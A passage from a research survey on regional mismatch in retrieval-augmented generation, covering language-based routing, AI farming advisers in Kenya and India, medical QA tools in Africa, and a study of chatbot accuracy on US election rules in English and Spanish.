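A classifier can learn less obvious clues from past searches. *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* (2025) trained one to pick relevant sources, which cut data traffic by up to 81% and delay by up to 53%. The answers were as accurate as those from searching every source, but no more accurate. Training such a classifier for local knowledge would require examples of which source answered which question, and these are scarce for poorly documented regions.

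#### Routing by the size of the collection

Ayela and Sahni (2026), in *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA*, let the amount of material in each language decide. Their system answers financial exam questions by retrieving similar questions with their solutions. If it has at least 20 solved questions in the user's language, it searches only those. If it has none, it searches all languages together. If it has between 1 and 19, it merges the two rankings with the formula

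$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{2}{60+r_{\text{local}}(d)}+\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{all}}(d)}$$

where r is a document's rank in each search, and a document missing from one ranking gets nothing for that term. A local document that ranks 19th in the local search scores at least 2/79, or about 0.025. The best document in any other language scores at most 1/61, or about 0.016. Every local document therefore ranks above every foreign one, and since the system keeps five, as few as five local documents would take all the places, however irrelevant they were. The formula looks like a compromise, but with a thin collection it acts like the local-only search that lowered scores in CORAL's tests.

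The final system never used this formula, because each of its six languages had at least 171 solved questions. When the team added 5,982 solved questions in Hindi, which previously had none, accuracy in Hindi rose only from 78% to 79%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 17 points higher in Hindi than the team's best open-weight system, and Ayela and Sahni conclude that the answering model limited performance more than retrieval did.

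#### Training a model to search

Newer systems learn how to search by trial and error. *CroSearch-R1* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train it to search several times and combine evidence from different languages. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach and penalises the model when knowledge in different languages conflicts. In *MARS* (2026), the model runs search commands directly on the text of the documents, without a retriever.

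These systems can correct a bad search, as CORAL does, but they choose queries and evidence within a multilingual collection instead of selecting sources by region. Current RAG research also tends to use "routing" for decisions other than which region's sources to search. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) defines it as deciding whether to search, how many resources to use for searching and which model to run. A system could make all three decisions well and still search the wrong country's documents.

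## Advice on farming, health and public services

A wrong answer only lowers a score in the tests described so far, but in a deployed service it may lead a farmer to buy a pesticide, a clinician to change a treatment or a voter to miss a deadline. Field evaluations mostly report answer quality or user satisfaction, not what happened afterwards. They also show that many bad answers have causes unrelated to region.

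### From a spoken question to farming advice

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services for small farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In its example, a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones one of the services and asks in Swahili when to plant. Software transcribes her speech and translates it into English. The system requests a weather forecast. A language model finds planting advice for Kenyan beans in a document collection and writes an answer. Other software translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud.

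If the collection's only planting calendar were for somewhere with different rainy seasons, the advice would be wrong for her region. But the system can also go wrong before it searches. Some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum". The speech software transcribed this as a similar-sounding word, which the translator turned into "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong subject. Google's translation model and Bhashini, which Collis and colleagues count among the best available, translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as "money". Adding more documents about farming in Bihar would not fix either error.

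Speech is even harder in Gikuyu, a Kenyan language with little digital text. Three of the organisations involved recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, of which 76 hours passed validation. The resulting speech model was the best available for Gikuyu at the time. Combining it with translation gave much worse results, possibly because different models write the language's accent marks differently.

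### What a farming collection contains

The best-documented of these services is Farmer.Chat, made by the non-profit Digital Green. In *Farmer.Chat*, Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024) report that 8,805 people in Kenya had asked it roughly 225,500 questions. The service searched expert-vetted documents, including training manuals, research papers and a table of banned farm products, along with transcripts of farming videos. GPT-4 filtered and reranked the passages, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

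The system answered about 75% of the questions. When GPT-4 sorted the unanswered ones, 66% were on subjects that the documents didn't cover well enough, 11% were about crops or livestock that the service didn't support, and 23% weren't about farming. The first two groups, which reflect gaps in the collection, made up about 19% of all questions (0.25 × 0.77). Leaving a question unanswered is better than giving another country's advice, because the farmer knows to ask someone else.

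The quality scores don't measure how often the answers were wrong for Kenya. Nearly 80% of answers scored high on faithfulness, which the paper describes as factual accuracy, but the score only measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer. Advice copied from an Indian manual could score perfectly and still recommend a product that Kenya has banned. Digital Green's staff also wrote most of the paper, and outsiders have had trouble checking the service. *AgroAskAI* (2025), which presents another farming adviser, reports that Farmer.Chat required users to upload their own material or join a registered team.

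Digital Green's later work gives better evidence that region matters. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of more than 25,000 question–answer pairs from India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Basic principles, such as the ratios of nutrients crops need, held across countries, but pests, approved pesticides and planting calendars required local expertise. For example, advice on rice pests differs between Bihar and western Kenya because the pests and the regulations differ. On these topics, a passage about another country would look relevant, but the review's finding doesn't show how many wrong answers came from such passages.

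Advice can also suit a country but be impractical on a particular farm. In a survey of over 800 users of the five services, half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get the recommended supplies or faced financial constraints. The survey combines these reasons, so it doesn't show how common each one was. Some Farmer.Chat users in Kenya also found the measurements in its answers too complex to apply, a problem with the wording and units rather than the facts.

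Standard tests tend to leave these details out. Collis and colleagues gave several models 114 questions, some chosen by agronomists and others common among the services' users, and had agronomists rate the answers. The ratings were very high, with no statistically significant differences between models. But the team found it hard to write questions with only one right answer, because farming advice depends on the previous crop, the fertiliser already applied and the supplies a farmer can afford. *Beyond the model*, by Kpodo and colleagues, recommends asking about specific local pests instead of general biology.

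### What local documents and human review cost

Most of the services in Kenya and Bihar used between a few dozen and more than 100 sources. Their developers had to find each document, sometimes negotiate access, and have qualified staff check that it was correct, current and relevant. Teams often repeated one another's work because there was no central list of available material. Most of the good, up-to-date documents were in English, and translating them couldn't add information about crops or local farming practices they didn't cover.

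A developer can save some of this work by using documents the government has already approved. Ulangizi, a WhatsApp service in Malawi, uses the agriculture ministry's manuals and takes questions in English or Chichewa, according to *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The need is great because only about 13% of Malawian farmers regularly get advice from trained officers, the magazine D+C reports. However, the ministry's manuals can't cover pests that arrived after they were published.

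Fanuel, Cook Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, propose limiting the collection to documents from verified local farm advisory services, labelling each document by location, and ranking those from the user's region first. This is more reliable than Simorgh's method of giving a bonus to passages that name the region, but it still depends on a local service having published something to search.

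Reviewing the answers takes more labour. For Digital Green's training data, four specialists with 5 to 10 years' experience corrected answers, added local details such as approved pesticide formulations, and excluded any answer that recommended a banned pesticide. Two reviewers independently scored 20% of the pairs and agreed on more than 90% of doses and application rates. If each review took ten minutes, 25,000 reviews would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing continues after the service launches, and Digital Green manually reviews 15% of its usage logs, according to O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming*. At that rate, the Kenyan questions alone would need about 34,000 reviews.

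The review produced useful training data. Digital Green broke the corrected answers into single facts, such as a fertiliser dose and when to apply it, and trained GPT-4o mini on them. On questions from Bihar, the share of the experts' facts that appeared in the model's answers rose from 26.2% to 50.3%. The F1 score, which combines this recall with precision, rose from 37.2% to 51.8%. If these are overall figures, precision fell from about 64% to 53%, so a larger share of the trained model's facts didn't match the experts' list, though some of those may have been true. The trained model answered without searching, and the team left a direct comparison with RAG for later, so the result doesn't show how much reviewed documents would improve a search.

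### Whether farmers gain or lose

Farmers who use these services generally like them. The survey of the five services used a net promoter score, which is the percentage of people very likely to recommend a service minus the percentage unlikely to. The average was 60, compared with 26 for digital farming services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. However, 30% of those surveyed had some higher education, a larger share than among small farmers in general.

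Users' satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether advice is right. One farmer in Meru County told Digital Green's researchers that the answers were "100% correct". Another had treated her cow's lumpy skin disease using Farmer.Chat's advice and saved the vet's fee. She was pleased with the result, but a farmer given a wrong answer might also skip the vet. Both women were lead farmers, who each pass information to 15 to 30 others, so a mistake could spread. Some users first try the advice on a small part of their land, which would reveal a fertiliser that doesn't work but not necessarily a pesticide that harms the person spraying it.

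Collis and colleagues warn that wrong advice can cause "substantial material harm", and Fanuel and colleagues say that advice suited to one region can be disastrous in another. Both warnings are reasonable inferences from how farming works, but neither is based on measured losses of crops or income.

Randomised trials could provide those measurements. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, which will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, yields and income. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, in the same registry, describes a trial that began in June 2026 in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. All the farmers in that trial can use the AI adviser, so it is less suited to showing what would have happened without one. If yields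 fell, researchers would still need to check the answers and the documents behind them before attributing the fall to region.

### Health advice

A medical answer can be correct in general but wrong for a clinic that follows different national guidelines or doesn't stock the recommended medicine. In the study described earlier, most chatbots made a simpler error, giving a person at risk of suicide another country's emergency number. This is the clearest measured regional error in health, but the study used test conversations, so it didn't measure whether these dangerous answers led to injuries.

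*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) is a medical test for Africa. *KGARevion* (2024), which used it to test a medical question-answering system, reports that the test has 15,275 questions across 32 specialties, from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries. *KGARevion* argues that models can't have seen the questions and answers because they came from healthcare systems whose data aren't online. That makes memorised answers less likely, but a model could still have learned the same medical facts from a textbook. To reveal regional mismatch, researchers would need to separate questions whose answers depend on national guidelines or available medicines from those about anatomy or symptoms that are the same everywhere.

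Some health systems put a trained person between the model and the patient. *ASHABot* (2024) presents a chatbot for community health workers in India, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool for clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda had used fixed decision trees to give reminders about common conditions, but the trees couldn't handle the variety of cases its clinicians saw. It then introduced a language model that clinicians could use to get feedback on a patient's visit.

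A clinician who knows which medicines are in stock can reject a suggestion that the clinic can't follow. This safeguard is weaker when the clinician doesn't know the right treatment, which is also when they are most likely to ask the system.

Penda audited 100 randomly selected cases to check the early version's safety, and it found some improvements in care after clinicians received the feedback. An audit of that size can detect common problems but easily misses rare ones. If 3% of cases contained a serious error, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

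### Election rules in English and Spanish

The most detailed evidence on public information comes from the United States. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 with web search available. They asked each model 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ones a voter might ask, such as whether they could vote by mail. The other five contained false or misleading claims.

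The researchers compiled the correct answers to the voter questions from official sources. They used a language model to look for possible errors, and seven analysts then classified each answer. An answer counted as complete if it was accurate, specific and clear.

| Model | Complete answers in English (%) | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | over 20 |
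| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 24 |
| Muse Spark | 61 | 23 |

Overall, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones were complete. Omissions caused about 64% of the difference. A Spanish answer might describe how to vote but leave out a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot for voters without the required identification. Outdated or inaccurate answers were also more common in Spanish (18%) than in English (12%). Literal translation caused some of the confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices.

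#### Old rules and missing searches

Election rules vary by region, but these results are mostly not evidence of regional mismatch. The English and Spanish questions were about the same states, so differences in the law can't explain the gap between the two languages. The researchers also set the location to the relevant state. One recurring error was the claim that anyone may return another voter's ballot. Some states restrict this, so the error could come from applying one state's rules to another. But the study had no category for errors of that kind, so it doesn't show how common they were.

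Many of the clearest errors used information for the right state but from the wrong year. Five of the six models gave Arizona voters' deadline for resolving a signature problem as five business days after the election, which was the earlier rule. The limit for 2026 was five calendar days. No model gave complete answers to more than 70% of the Arizona questions, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find. For Ohio, the share of complete answers ranged from 30% to 83% across models, which suggests that the information was available but some models used it badly.

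Some Spanish answers may have been worse because the model didn't search. When answers to voter questions cited no source, only a third were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. According to the report, one in six Spanish answers to questions with false claims had no linked source, compared with about 3% in English. If the same share of Spanish answers to voter questions had no source, at least 64% of those with sources would have been complete, because (55 − 10/6) ÷ (5/6) = 64. Missing searches could then account for about half of the gap between English and Spanish.

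The models' ability to write Spanish is probably not the main problem, since they rejected the false claims almost as often in Spanish (89%) as in English (91%). Journalists and fact-checkers had covered those claims extensively, and rejecting a claim requires less detail than explaining how to vote.

Election offices can correct some of the errors by removing or archiving old pages and updating PDFs. Developers can make models include a warning that a rule may have changed, since answers about recent or conditional rules often sounded certain. Models were similarly overconfident on *MSQA*.

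For this study, the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, which probably made errors more common than they would be nationally. They asked each question once per model and language, and reached five of the models through developer interfaces that may lack the consumer apps' election safeguards. They had to collect answers from Meta's Muse Spark manually, so its results aren't directly comparable with the rest.

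Spanish has abundant digital text, and official guidance on American elections is easy to find online. Someone asking in Oromo about a local permit has neither advantage, so the answers may well be worse, but we can't tell from this study how much worse. The researchers judged that 12% of the English answers to voter questions could meaningfully mislead someone, but they didn't follow any voters to see whether anyone lost a vote as a result.
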